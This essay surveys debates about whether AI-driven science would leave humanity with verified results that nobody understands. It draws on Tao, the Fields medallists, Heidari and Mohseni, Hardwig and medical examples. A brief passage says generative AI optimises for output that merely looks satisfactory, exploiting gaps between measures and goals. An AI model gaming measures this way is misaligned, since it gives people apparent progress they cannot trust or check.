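# Loss of human understanding when science is done by superintelligence

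## Knowing that something is true and understanding why

If AI systems come to do most scientific research, people may accumulate correct and useful results that nobody understands. How much that would matter depends on the difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary oracle that correctly answers any question. It can provide a vaccine against a new virus, a proof of an old conjecture or the structure of a protein that nobody has imaged. But it never gives its reasons, and people may be unable to work them out for themselves.

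Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist, and Aydin Mohseni, a philosopher, think that most people would use the oracle's answers and would be right to. But nobody in such a world could explain why the vaccine works or carry on if the oracle went away. Heidari and Mohseni assume an AI that does the central work of science better than people do, with fewer errors, less bias and less wasted effort, so their case doesn't depend on AI making mistakes, as present systems do.

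The physicist David Deutsch (1996), in *The Theory of Everything*, imagined an oracle from another planet that predicts the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. Given the design of a spaceship, it might predict an explosion on takeoff, but it could not tell the engineers how to prevent the explosion. To work that out, they would have to understand how the ship was supposed to fly. Deutsch concluded that such an oracle would replace laboratories but would not reduce the need for theories, because people can already learn the outcome of any experiment by performing it. His argument has less force against Heidari and Mohseni's oracle, because people could ask it for a spaceship that works, not just for a prediction. They would then have the spaceship, even if they still did not understand it.

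### One fact, known in several ways

A small piece of mathematics makes the distinction concrete. Add up the odd numbers in order, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 and so on, and the running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16, which are the square numbers. The general claim is that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*²:

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2*n* − 1) = *n*²

A pupil may believe that the first n odd numbers add up to n² because a teacher says so. Coming to know something from a trusted source, without grasping the reasons, is called testimony. The pupil's belief still counts as knowledge, which is roughly a true belief held on good grounds, and the pupil can use it to work out that the first hundred odd numbers add up to 10,000 without adding them.

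A more independent pupil might check the claim by induction, which means proving it for the number 1 and then showing that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. For *n* = 1 the claim is that 1 = 1², which is true. If the first *k* odd numbers add up to *k*², then adding the next odd number, 2*k* + 1, gives *k*² + 2*k* + 1, which equals (*k* + 1)². So the claim also holds for *k* + 1, and therefore for every positive whole number. The pupil no longer has to trust the teacher, but could agree with every line of the proof and still wonder why odd numbers should have anything to do with squares.

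Then the teacher draws a square of dots, with a number in place of each dot to mark the layer it belongs to:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

A single 1 is in the corner. Three 2s form an L around it, completing a square two dots wide. Five 3s form a larger L around that square, and seven 4s form the next. Enlarging a square *k* dots wide by one row and one column takes *k* dots down one side, *k* along the other and one for the corner, which makes 2*k* + 1, the next odd number. Adding up the odd numbers from 1 therefore always gives a square, because each new odd number is the border that turns one square into the next.

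The drawing, with those few words about arms and corners, is an explanation because it answers the question why in a form that someone can write down and pass on. Understanding exists only in someone's mind, such as that of a pupil who has grasped the explanation. An explanation can lie unread in a library for centuries, and a pupil can copy the drawing neatly and recite the words without seeing the point.

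The induction contains the same reason as the picture, since 2*k* + 1 is exactly the gap between *k*² and (*k* + 1)², and a pupil at ease with algebra may see it there straight away. Whichever proof someone reads, whether they understand it or have only checked it depends on how much they have grasped. Heidari and Mohseni say much the same of machine-found proofs. A mathematician who goes through one line by line may learn that the result holds without learning why, which they consider closer to hearing it from a reliable source than to grasping it. Philosophers dispute whether testimony can ever convey understanding directly. It can certainly supply the explanation, but the hearer still has to grasp it.

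### How to tell whether someone understands

A teacher could test a pupil's understanding by asking for an explanation in the pupil's own words, but the pupil might only be reciting one. A better test is to change the problem. If the sum starts at 3 instead of 1, the corner dot is missing and the total is one less than a square. For even numbers, each border can have one arm a dot longer than the other. The borders then hold 2, 4, 6 dots and so on, and together they form a rectangle *n* dots by *n* + 1, so the first *n* even numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1). The idea also works for solid blocks. Enlarging a cube of side *k* by one layer takes three faces of *k*² blocks, three edges of *k* blocks and one corner block, so the running totals of 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on are cubes. A pupil who had only checked the induction would struggle with these questions, because induction tests a formula that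 one already has and doesn't supply a new one.

Philosophers of science use much the same tests. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) treats correct answers to "what if things had been different" questions as a key sign of scientific understanding. It extends the idea to technology, where the question is what would happen if someone changed a device's design. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, take up a criterion that the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005. On that criterion, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a swarm of moving molecules can see, without calculating the exact figure, that heating a sealed container raises the pressure,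 because faster molecules strike the walls harder and more often.

The physicist Mario Krenn wants to understand why a design works so that he can apply the idea to new cases. His programs design experiments in quantum optics that no human had found, and understanding one of the designs usually took weeks. His team then built Theseus, a program that presents its designs as simplified graphs. One design produced a kind of entanglement between qubits (quantum systems with two levels). The researchers recognised at once why it worked and extended it to systems with more levels. Without that understanding, they would have had to run the program again for each new case.

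Successful prediction is a weaker sign of understanding. Deutsch compares memorising the astronomical archives with memorising a formula for the positions of the planets. The formula covers infinitely many more cases, including future ones, but in Deutsch's view it expresses no more understanding of why the planets move as they do. Many accounts, including Heidari and Mohseni's, are less strict and count the ability to predict as one part of understanding, but on either view a table of right answers falls well short of understanding.

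Understanding comes in degrees. Millions of people take metformin for diabetes, and Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* that after about 70 years of use, researchers still don't fully know how it works. But they do know where it came from, what it does to patients, and what the trials found, so it would be misleading to group it with a pill from the oracle.

No single person grasps every part of a modern particle experiment or a long proof with many contributors, but it seems natural to say that the field understands it. Heidari and Mohseni accept this if each part is understood by some human member and the community as a whole can check and contest the result. Without such a condition, "the field understands it" could be true when nobody understands any of it. They also think a community should be able to challenge a claim as well as explain it, reject it if necessary, and keep the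 skills to go on working without a particular AI system. They call a claim a verified finding when accepted methods have confirmed it, and an understood finding once members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. Everything the oracle returns could eventually be verified without any of it being understood.

### Epistemic opacity

People may fail to understand what a machine has found even if they can inspect the machine. The usual term for this obstacle is epistemic opacity, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) defined in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. So the same process can be opaque to a novice but not to an expert, and it can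 become clear to a person over time. Humphreys calls a process "essentially epistemically opaque" to a person if the person could never know all those elements, given the kind of being the person is.

A process can be opaque simply because it is long. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. A weather simulation consists of ordinary arithmetic, and a schoolchild could check any line of it. But a person checking one operation a second without stopping would need about 32 years to check a billion, and a single forecast takes far more than a billion operations.

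Even with unlimited patience, people could not follow a process that runs on concepts they do not have. Humphreys took up this problem in later work on deep neural networks, programs that learn from data by adjusting a very large number of internal connections. Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* reconstructs the argument and gives an example from psychiatry. A psychiatrist who helps to build a model by hand might choose the thickness of the brain's cortex as an input, since that quantity has a meaning in the field. A network that forms its own features from brain scans may use numerical combinations that mean nothing to any psychiatrist. Such a network also spreads each feature over many units, and each unit contributes to many features, so nobody can interpret the network one unit at a time. Humphreys and his co-author Rafael Alvarado wondered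 whether some of these representations might be "permanently unknowable".

Ratti thinks Humphreys overstated the problem of opacity. A network that classifies tumours may be useless to someone who wants to know the mechanism of a cancer, because nobody can translate its parts into biological ones. Sorting tumours into types doesn't require that translation, since doctors can compare the classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. People also choose the data, the problem and the measure of success. This is a fair correction about control, but it does little to resolve the question of understanding, because opacity still hinders explanation in Ratti's example.

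A process can be opaque without its result being opaque. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser 2026) points out that human minds are often opaque to each other in Humphreys' sense. No one can trace the events in a mathematician's brain that led to an idea, but this does no harm as long as the mathematician can write the idea down in a form that others can follow. Likewise, a neural network that no one can interpret could produce a proof that people can read. Carter, a computational biologist, separates the effort to see inside neural networks from the question of whether people will understand their results. Those results might involve concepts that don't map onto human ones, or take a form better suited to other AI systems than to human readers.

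### The worry about superintelligence

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research. In 2009, Humphreys considered science beyond human abilities and distinguished a "hybrid scenario", in which people and machines do science together, from an "automated scenario", in which machines do all of it. Even the hybrid scenario raised what Humphreys called the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. A superintelligence could bring about the automated scenario.

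The worry is that such a system would make discoveries faster than people could study them, through reasoning too long to follow and perhaps in concepts that no human has. King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* reports the term "alien science" for this prospect. People would accept the results on testimony, because the system had so often been right. They would be epistemically dependent on it, meaning that they relied on it for knowledge they could not check. Everyone already relies on others like this, and few patients could check their doctor's pharmacology. But there is usually a pharmacologist who understands the drug, at least in part, while there might be no one who understands the superintelligence's results. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and recent proofs found by machines raise the question on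 a smaller scale. With superintelligence it could extend to most of what science discovers, and medicines might work and theorems might be true without any human being able to explain why.

People who take this prospect seriously disagree about what it would mean. According to the loss view, science that no human understands has lost an essential part of its purpose. Holders of the results view think that reliable results are what matter, whether or not anyone understands them. The teaching view is that AI can explain its discoveries well enough for human understanding to survive or even grow.

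## The view that science without human understanding has lost its purpose

Mathematicians have made the fullest case for the loss view, and they began making it long before computers could do research. In the early 1990s, the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the mathematician Frank Quinn objected to speculative mathematics, in which people announce results based on intuition before they have a complete proof. One of their examples was the Fields Medalist William Thurston, who had found a deep pattern in the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces but, according to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), never fully published the proof. Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) with an account of what mathematicians are trying to achieve, which holders of the loss view still quote.

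### Thurston's measure of success

Thurston thought people who ask how mathematicians prove theorems assume that progress consists of proving theorems. He preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He wrote that their success depends on "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

Computers had helped Thurston see the difference between wanting answers and wanting understanding. People new to programming might print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find they had no real use for the list, because they had wanted to understand the primes. He explained the long argument over the four-colour theorem in the same way. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match, and its 1976 proof relied on a massive computation. Thurston thought that few people doubted the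 result, and that the critics were unhappy because they still wanted a proof that a person could understand.

He also thought that people understand the same piece of mathematics in many ways. The derivative of a function measures how fast its value changes. A student can picture it as the slope of a curve, as the speed of a moving object, or as what the curve looks like under an increasingly powerful microscope, and Thurston listed several more. He warned that the differences between these ideas start to disappear once someone translates them into precise definitions. A proof can therefore be logically complete and still leave out the ways of thinking that Thurston considered the real product. Specialists pass these on largely by talking and drawing. One specialist can often explain a new theorem to another in minutes, while the written version runs to 15 or 20 pages and takes hours or days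 to read.

People who quote Thurston often forget that he was defending his own work. Jaffe and Quinn (1994), in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, praised his essay but thought that he had steered the discussion away from reliability and the written record. He could do so because he believed that mathematicians already had good ways of catching mistakes. He called formal proofs, which spell out every step in a logical language so that a program can check it, "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" at the time, although he welcomed the efforts to produce them. His critics accused him of having more insight than proof, whereas the worry about AI is that mathematicians will have more proof than insight. Thurston's measure applies just as well to that worry, since a library of theorems that nobody understands falls short by it in the same way as the list of primes.

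### The Fields medallists' declaration

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) protested that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. Their protest came on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They agreed that AI could now solve major open problems in many fields, and that it might enhance and speed up real mathematical study.

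The medallists called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Until recently, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea. Other mathematicians then studied, discussed and simplified the idea, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. The solution was valuable largely because of the idea and this later work. If an AI system delivers only the solution, mathematicians get the answer without the understanding that used to accompany it. The medallists feared that a flood of such answers could "destroy fertile ground", and that the ideas in them would never become fully alive without people willing to develop them and pass them on.

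Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, put the principle more bluntly in a comment that the University of Edinburgh published: "The goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics". More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

Even people who agree with the principle have doubted whether mathematicians live by it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan pointed out that universities and journals had spent decades rewarding people for the number of results they produced. He found it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being good at what it rewards. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly argues that finished results were always the "residue" of mathematical work, and that the profession had mistaken the residue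 for the product before AI models existed. This criticism is awkward for the medallists but doesn't refute them, because rewarding results can do little harm for years if understanding nearly always comes with them.

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposed a remedy in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He wants universities to give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have traditionally given to proofs of open problems.

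Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that mathematics was facing a crisis and that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He got nowhere, but he discovered patterns in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials.

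But Gowers did not accept that understanding is the goal and problem-solving merely a means to it. He sees a spectrum, from mathematicians who mainly want to understand and solve problems to do so, to those who mainly want to solve problems and need understanding for that. He counted himself among the many people whose temperament the letter might seem to call "wrong", and he feared that the community would become bitterly divided.

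His objection counts against Scholze's version of the loss view, which holds that understanding is the only goal of mathematics. If a mathematician mainly wanted to know whether a conjecture was true, a reliable answer from a machine would achieve that purpose, though coming second might be disappointing. The objection does not refute the medallists' other claim, that solutions used to bring understanding and may now stop doing so.

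### Tao's five stages

A month earlier, Tao had worked out how that might happen in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). He asks readers to suppose, whether or not they believe it or like it, that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics. He then tries to write down what mathematicians want from problem-solving, revising the goal each time he finds a way to meet it that would leave them dissatisfied.

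Tao starts with the goal of solving as many unsolved problems as possible. But someone could pursue that goal by producing large numbers of wrong solutions, and mathematicians already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of famous conjectures by email. So he adds that people must verify the solutions. Formal proofs help a great deal with verification. Once a program such as Lean, a widely used language and checker for formal proofs, has accepted a proof, readers no longer have to rely on the author's reputation or care to trust that it is correct.

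But a long proof could pass the checker without anyone understanding it, including the people who asked the AI for it. Tao saw this beginning to happen on a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The site had dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, but experts had yet to vouch for a substantial number of them. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs said they were not qualified to judge them. Tao therefore revises the goal again to require that authors also explain their results clearly enough for other mathematicians to understand them.

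Tao finds the grammar and formatting of AI-written proofs almost flawless, but they often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the most interesting ones. He expects AI systems to improve, but worries that their writing may then become too smooth. When human authors have struggled with part of a proof, readers can usually see it in the text, perhaps from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful intermediate step, and learn where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. By struggling through such papers, he learned how Bourgain thought, and he eventually began to seek out Bourgain's work.

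Even a correct and readable proof may have no effect on the field, so Tao's next revision requires the community to digest and accept it. Digesting a correct result means turning it into something the community understands, teaches and builds on. Authors can help by describing their false starts as well as their successes, but they can't digest the result for everyone else.

With the last revision, mathematicians must also incorporate the result into the definitive theory of the field. They find its natural level of generality, replace the first proof with the right one, connect it to neighbouring results and put it in the textbooks. Tao considers this the slowest part of the process and the most valuable. Many applications become possible only afterwards, and AI systems themselves learned mathematics from the theories that people had put in order in this way. The full sequence is:

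```
proof generation
  → verification
  → clear exposition
  → digestion and acceptance
  → incorporation into the definitive theory
```

Mathematicians had only ever made generating proofs an explicit goal. They could leave their other aims unstated because progress on one aim usually brought progress on the others. Whoever solved a hard problem tended to invent a technique, other people took it up, and their students wrote the textbooks. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of the field's health.

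Tao explains why this may stop by citing Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He thinks AI is especially likely to cause this. Generative systems optimise for output that looks satisfactory, so they are good at finding the gap between a measure and what it was meant to track. AI companies also stand to profit from achievements they can count and quote. Formal checking closes much of that gap for correctness, since a proof that merely looks right will not pass. No comparable check exists for the later stages, where people have to do most of the work at their own pace.

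Tao predicted "proof indigestion", in which proofs accumulate faster than people can verify, write up, referee or absorb them. Less than two months after he wrote this, OpenAI released more than 700 research papers in one day. The number theorist Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, found "some tremendous ideas" in them but called the papers "atrociously written" and noted that some were wrong. He still thinks his colleagues have no reason to be sad. The papers barely touched the central problems of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. He argues that solving all of these problems would no more have finished number theory than the periodic table finished chemistry.

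In response to the coming glut, Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. He regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a program has verified every step.

"Incomplete" is a well-chosen word because it implies that mathematicians have more to do without questioning the theorem's truth. The talk is also a practical test. Authors could prepare for it with an AI tutor, and if they could then answer an expert audience's questions, the rule would have achieved its purpose. The rule's weakness is that it would keep true and possibly useful theorems out of the journals until someone had mastered them. Heidari and Mohseni would let such results into the record with a label stating whether any human can explain why they hold. That seems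 better, since mathematicians need to see a result before they can work on understanding it.

### Answers and solutions

The day after the medallists' declaration, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede made the stronger claim, in *After Math* (2026), that AI had not really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish two notions of proof. A proof in the logical sense is a valid chain of deductions, such as a Lean proof, that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use for further work.

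In the past, a logical proof nearly always came with understanding, because nobody could construct an enormously complicated proof without first grasping the ideas that made the theorem true. AI systems can now produce the logical proof without the understanding. De Toffoli and Duede say that mathematicians then have an answer but not a solution. They compare OpenAI's result to the number 42, the computer's answer to the ultimate question in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, though they acknowledge that OpenAI supplied much more, including a Lean proof and a manuscript. In their view, it was not yet clear that these gave mathematicians the kind of understanding they expect from a proof.

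De Toffoli and Duede think insight without correctness is also not enough, because a genuine solution has to be both correct and intelligible. One of their examples is Thurston, whose incomplete proofs, Jaffe and Quinn complained, could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" to other mathematicians. Another is the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Its human proof was so hard to check that Thomas Hales started a project to formalise it. They add that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, asks for a proof because a proof "gives not only certitude, but also understanding".

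De Toffoli and Duede returned to the subject in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, written after an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. They argue that proofs have a special status because a proof gives people reasons to believe a theorem without relying on testimony. Mathematicians trust each other all the time, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. On this account, intelligibility is part of how a proof justifies belief, because it allows people to check the proof themselves.

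### A loss, or a new definition of proof?

The magazine that published the essay on the Riemann hypothesis introduced it as offering a "radical new definition" of proof. If that is right, De Toffoli and Duede's argument is too easy, because defining a proof as something people can understand rules out unintelligible proofs before anyone examines a theorem. They also acknowledge that many people regard formal proof as the ideal, and suggest that mathematicians may now need a new ideal. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts, which also published Doğan's reply. He argued that what counts as a valid proof has changed before, and that mathematicians already rely on some arguments that run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb.

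The demand for understanding is not new. Thurston made it in 1994, and in the 1970s philosophers were asking whether the computer had proved the four-colour theorem or only shown it to be true. The complaint is better tested by restating it without the disputed word "solved". Suppose mathematicians have a certified answer to a famous question, but nobody can say what makes it true or use the idea elsewhere. They still lack something they wanted, whatever they call what they have, so the complaint has substance. De Toffoli and Duede's statement that AI has not "really" solved the problem adds little to it except a choice of words for people to argue about.

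Mathematicians can lack the idea behind the machine's proof without having lost anything. Before the proof, they had neither the answer nor the idea, and now they have the answer. To show that they are worse off, anyone who calls this a loss has to identify something that people used to have, or would have gained without the machine.

Thurston described a case of this from his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He proved dramatic theorems faster than he could write them up, and within a couple of years other mathematicians began to leave the field. They told each other that Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped choosing the subject. Thurston thought that many interesting and probably approachable questions remained. He blamed the departures on his papers, which were hard to follow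 without his background, and on his assumption that people wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand things for themselves and earn credit for theorems. By 1994, he thought, few people understood the subject nearly as well as mathematicians had at its height.

This is one man's recollection of one field, and other explanations are possible. It is still uncomfortable evidence, because the person who had found the results understood them completely and could answer questions about them, and there might be no such person when an AI finds the results.

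Gowers fears the same outcome for mathematics as a whole. His *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (July 2026) was a response to recommendations on AI that mathematicians and other scholars had drawn up the month before. He asks readers to imagine a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers would survive, but no one would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. Then he imagines that AI makes people unwilling to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, the literature might be far larger than today, with no community that understood it.

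Gowers thinks people should try very hard to prevent this, and he would start by changing who gets the credit. If one person gets a proof from an AI with a single request and another works out how to explain it, he would give most of the credit to the second person. But he doubts this would protect human experts for long, since AI may learn to write the explanations too. His scenario describes a loss, because a living body of expertise would disappear. However, it depends on a prediction about what people will do, and they might keep studying mathematics for pleasure, as people still play chess.

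### The natural sciences

This view is harder to defend for the natural sciences than for mathematics, because people have more obvious reasons to want results from them. A vaccine could save millions of lives even if nobody could explain it, whereas an unexplained theorem may be useful to very few people. Curing disease has always been one of biology's purposes, and a biology nobody understands could still do that.

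*After science* (James Evans and Eamon Duede, 2025) argues that the relation between these purposes is changing. In its account, curiosity historically led people to seek a better understanding of nature, and greater control over nature often followed. With AI, control is starting to outpace understanding, and in some cases it seems possible without any understanding. Evans and Duede think this could weaken the curiosity that drives scientists to look for new questions and methods. Thurston saw something similar in foliations, where a supply of answers reduced people's interest in the questions. Evans and Duede conclude that whatever comes "after science" will have to rely more and more on human curiosity.

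Heidari and Mohseni offer the most careful version of the loss view for science in general. They claim that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding", pursued in the service of human ends and values. By this they mean a grasp of how and why the world works that the members of a community divide among themselves and pass on to new members. An archive of results that no one could teach, which is the situation Gowers imagined, would not count as durable understanding. They include human ends and values because facts alone can't settle which things are worth understanding. Since they treat understanding as only one of several aims, they can accept that cures and predictions are also valuable, so much of Gowers's objection to the medallists doesn't apply to them.

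They give three reasons for their principle. One is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. Another is that understanding is useful, because people who understand a system can anticipate and fix its failures, including failures of the AI they depend on. An AI that has been more accurate than human scientists so far may not stay accurate in a new domain, and may not be pursuing human goals. This reason is especially strong outside mathematics. A proof checker can settle whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but a successful drug trial shows what happened to the patients in the trial, and someone who knows why the drug worked can better predict who else it will help.

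The remaining reason is collective self-determination. A society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and Heidari and Mohseni argue that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. They admit that the instrumental reason would matter less if researchers could verify that AI systems were reliable and shared human aims, but the other two reasons would matter as much as before.

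Heidari and Mohseni's argument from self-determination probably proves less than they need. Voters can make a reasonable decision about a medicine if they know its benefits, risks and costs, even if no one knows its mechanism. Heidari and Mohseni point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full explanation of how it worked, and they would let people use an AI-found treatment while researchers tried to explain it. The argument is stronger where the consequences are hard to observe or slow to appear. If an AI recommended a change to the atmosphere whose effects would take fifty years to emerge, people who did not understand the climate could only accept or reject its forecast.

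Heidari and Mohseni also answer the objection that science has always been losing understanding. Few physicists can derive all the results that their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do their statistical software's calculations by hand. They reply that when people gave up a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to others, such as toolmakers or specialists, who could still answer questions about it. AI can take over a task and leave no human who understands it. Earlier tools also automated only single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can carry out the whole cycle of research, including the criticism that would otherwise have helped people notice that something was wrong.

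Heidari and Mohseni don't rule out counting AI systems as members of the scientific community, which might make the systems' understanding part of the community's. But they think that understanding serves human ends only when humans hold it. If AI understood nature and no person did, they think, people would still have control over things they could not explain.

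## The view that reliable results are enough

People who hold the results view think that being able to control things, even if nobody can explain them, may be most of what people wanted from science. *Scientific slop*, an article about AI in genomics, cites biologists' reaction to AlphaFold as evidence. Researchers around the world adopted the program and cited it nearly 50,000 times, and nobody held an inquiry into whether humans should keep doing the work themselves. The article concludes that scientists "valued the result, not the process". But a biologist who uses AlphaFold every day may still wish that someone could explain how proteins fold, so the results view needs better evidence than the tool's popularity.

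### Scientists already depend on work they cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher Hardwig listed some things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. In some cases he doubted he could do it at all. He had struggled so badly with first-year calculus that he thought he might never be able to assess the evidence for relativity.

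Hardwig argued that such beliefs can still be rational. If a patient has good reason to think that a cardiologist has studied the evidence for a drug, the patient has good reason to believe that the drug works. This reason is odd because it concerns the cardiologist and doesn't add to the evidence for the drug. But he concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because patients who insisted on judging for themselves would usually judge worse.

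Scientists are in the patient's position for much of their own work. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then analysed the results, measuring 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if their result required it. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the knower is the whole community.

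If physicists may use a number from a colleague whose work they can't check, it seems they may also use one from an AI system with a better record. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, offers a reason why they shouldn't. Only people can betray our trust, and a machine that fails can do no more than disappoint us. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust its designers and builders, who do understand it and can answer for it. If even a neural network's developers can't follow how it reaches its results, scientists have nobody to trust in this way.

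Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies that scientists don't need such a person, only convincing empirical evidence that the network is reliable for the task at hand and trustworthy researchers who have tested it properly. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, which biologists can rely on without anyone understanding everything it learned.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends "computational reliabilism", the view that an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, even if no one can see inside it. Signs of reliability include formal methods, performance measures and the competence of the experts involved. In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) answers Koskinen by pointing out that parents take responsibility for a three-year-old without understanding the computations in the child's brain,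 and that researchers don't fully understand their own minds either. Peters thinks this is why scientific communities developed outside checks on researchers' claims, and that they could apply similar checks to AI.

The best reply comes from Hardwig's own paper, where he wrote that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Heidari and Mohseni likewise accept dependence on a human expert because a member of the community still has the understanding, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If no human understands an AI's output, there is no such person. They grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge but regard understanding as a separate aim of science.

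Ortmann's chain does end with people who have evidence, but their evidence is about how often the system has been right about proteins, not why this protein has this shape. Ortmann set out to answer whether using the result is justified, and this evidence seems enough for that. It helps less when a result looks wrong. Before the 99 physicists published, they met to argue about how they had analysed the data, and anyone who doubted a number could ask the person responsible for it. A tester who knows only the success rate can say that the system is usually right, but can't tell whether this result is an exception.

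### Medicines that worked before anyone could explain them

William Morton successfully used ether as an anaesthetic in 1846, and scientists have been trying to explain general anaesthesia ever since. This is difficult partly because substances as different as ether and xenon gas have the same effect. *Touch, light, wounding*, a review of how anaesthetics affect plants, describes the main attempts. Around 1900, Hans Horst Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton found that the drugs' potency was related to how well they dissolved in fat. They proposed that anaesthetics disrupt the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984, Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb found the same relation in a firefly protein with no fat present, which suggested that the drugs act on proteins instead.

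Researchers later found that many anaesthetics act on a receptor called GABA-A, while ketamine blocks a different one. According to *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, it is still not clear which targets matter most. More recently, Jepson, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Single-Molecule and Super-Resolution Diffusion Quantification Unveils Reversible Enhancement of Lipid-Membrane Diffusivity* that anaesthetics at clinical doses let molecules move more freely within lipid membranes. They still call the molecular mechanism of anaesthesia "a mystery".

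Psychiatrists have also used lithium to treat bipolar disorder for about 75 years, but *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) reports that nobody has fully worked out how it helps. One theory was that lithium works by suppressing cyclic AMP, a molecule that carries signals inside cells. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* describes experiments in which lithium blocked the cyclic AMP response in patients. But if this were the main mechanism, chemists should have been able to make a useful drug that targeted it more precisely, and they haven't.

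These cases are strong evidence for the results view. If doctors had refused to use anaesthetics until they understood them, surgeons would have operated on conscious patients for the last 180 years.

But people who had effective drugs kept trying to learn how those drugs worked, partly for practical reasons. In the early 1960s, doctors in Australia reported that a 21-year-old man had become dangerously hot during anaesthesia. Ten members of his family had already died under anaesthesia. According to *Malignant Hyperthermia in Sweden*, doctors now recognise this as an inherited reaction to certain anaesthetics and a muscle relaxant. In the 1970s the reaction killed most patients who had it, but recent studies commonly report a death rate of about 5 to 10 per cent.

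Doctors now know a good deal about how the reaction works. Bilmen and Gupta (2025) explain in *Keeping it in the family* that the anaesthetic makes muscle cells release calcium uncontrollably. The muscles tighten, use up energy and produce heat, and pumping the calcium back uses still more energy. The drug dantrolene can stop this process by switching off the channel that releases the calcium. Knowing this helps doctors make sense of the symptoms, and knowing the genes involved helps them find relatives at risk.

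This example shows that understanding can reveal when a method will fail, but it doesn't show that people need a complete explanation. Doctors learned why anaesthesia sometimes kills without learning how it produces unconsciousness. Better monitoring and family investigations also helped reduce deaths, and a family with ten such deaths had reason to worry even without a theory of calcium's role.

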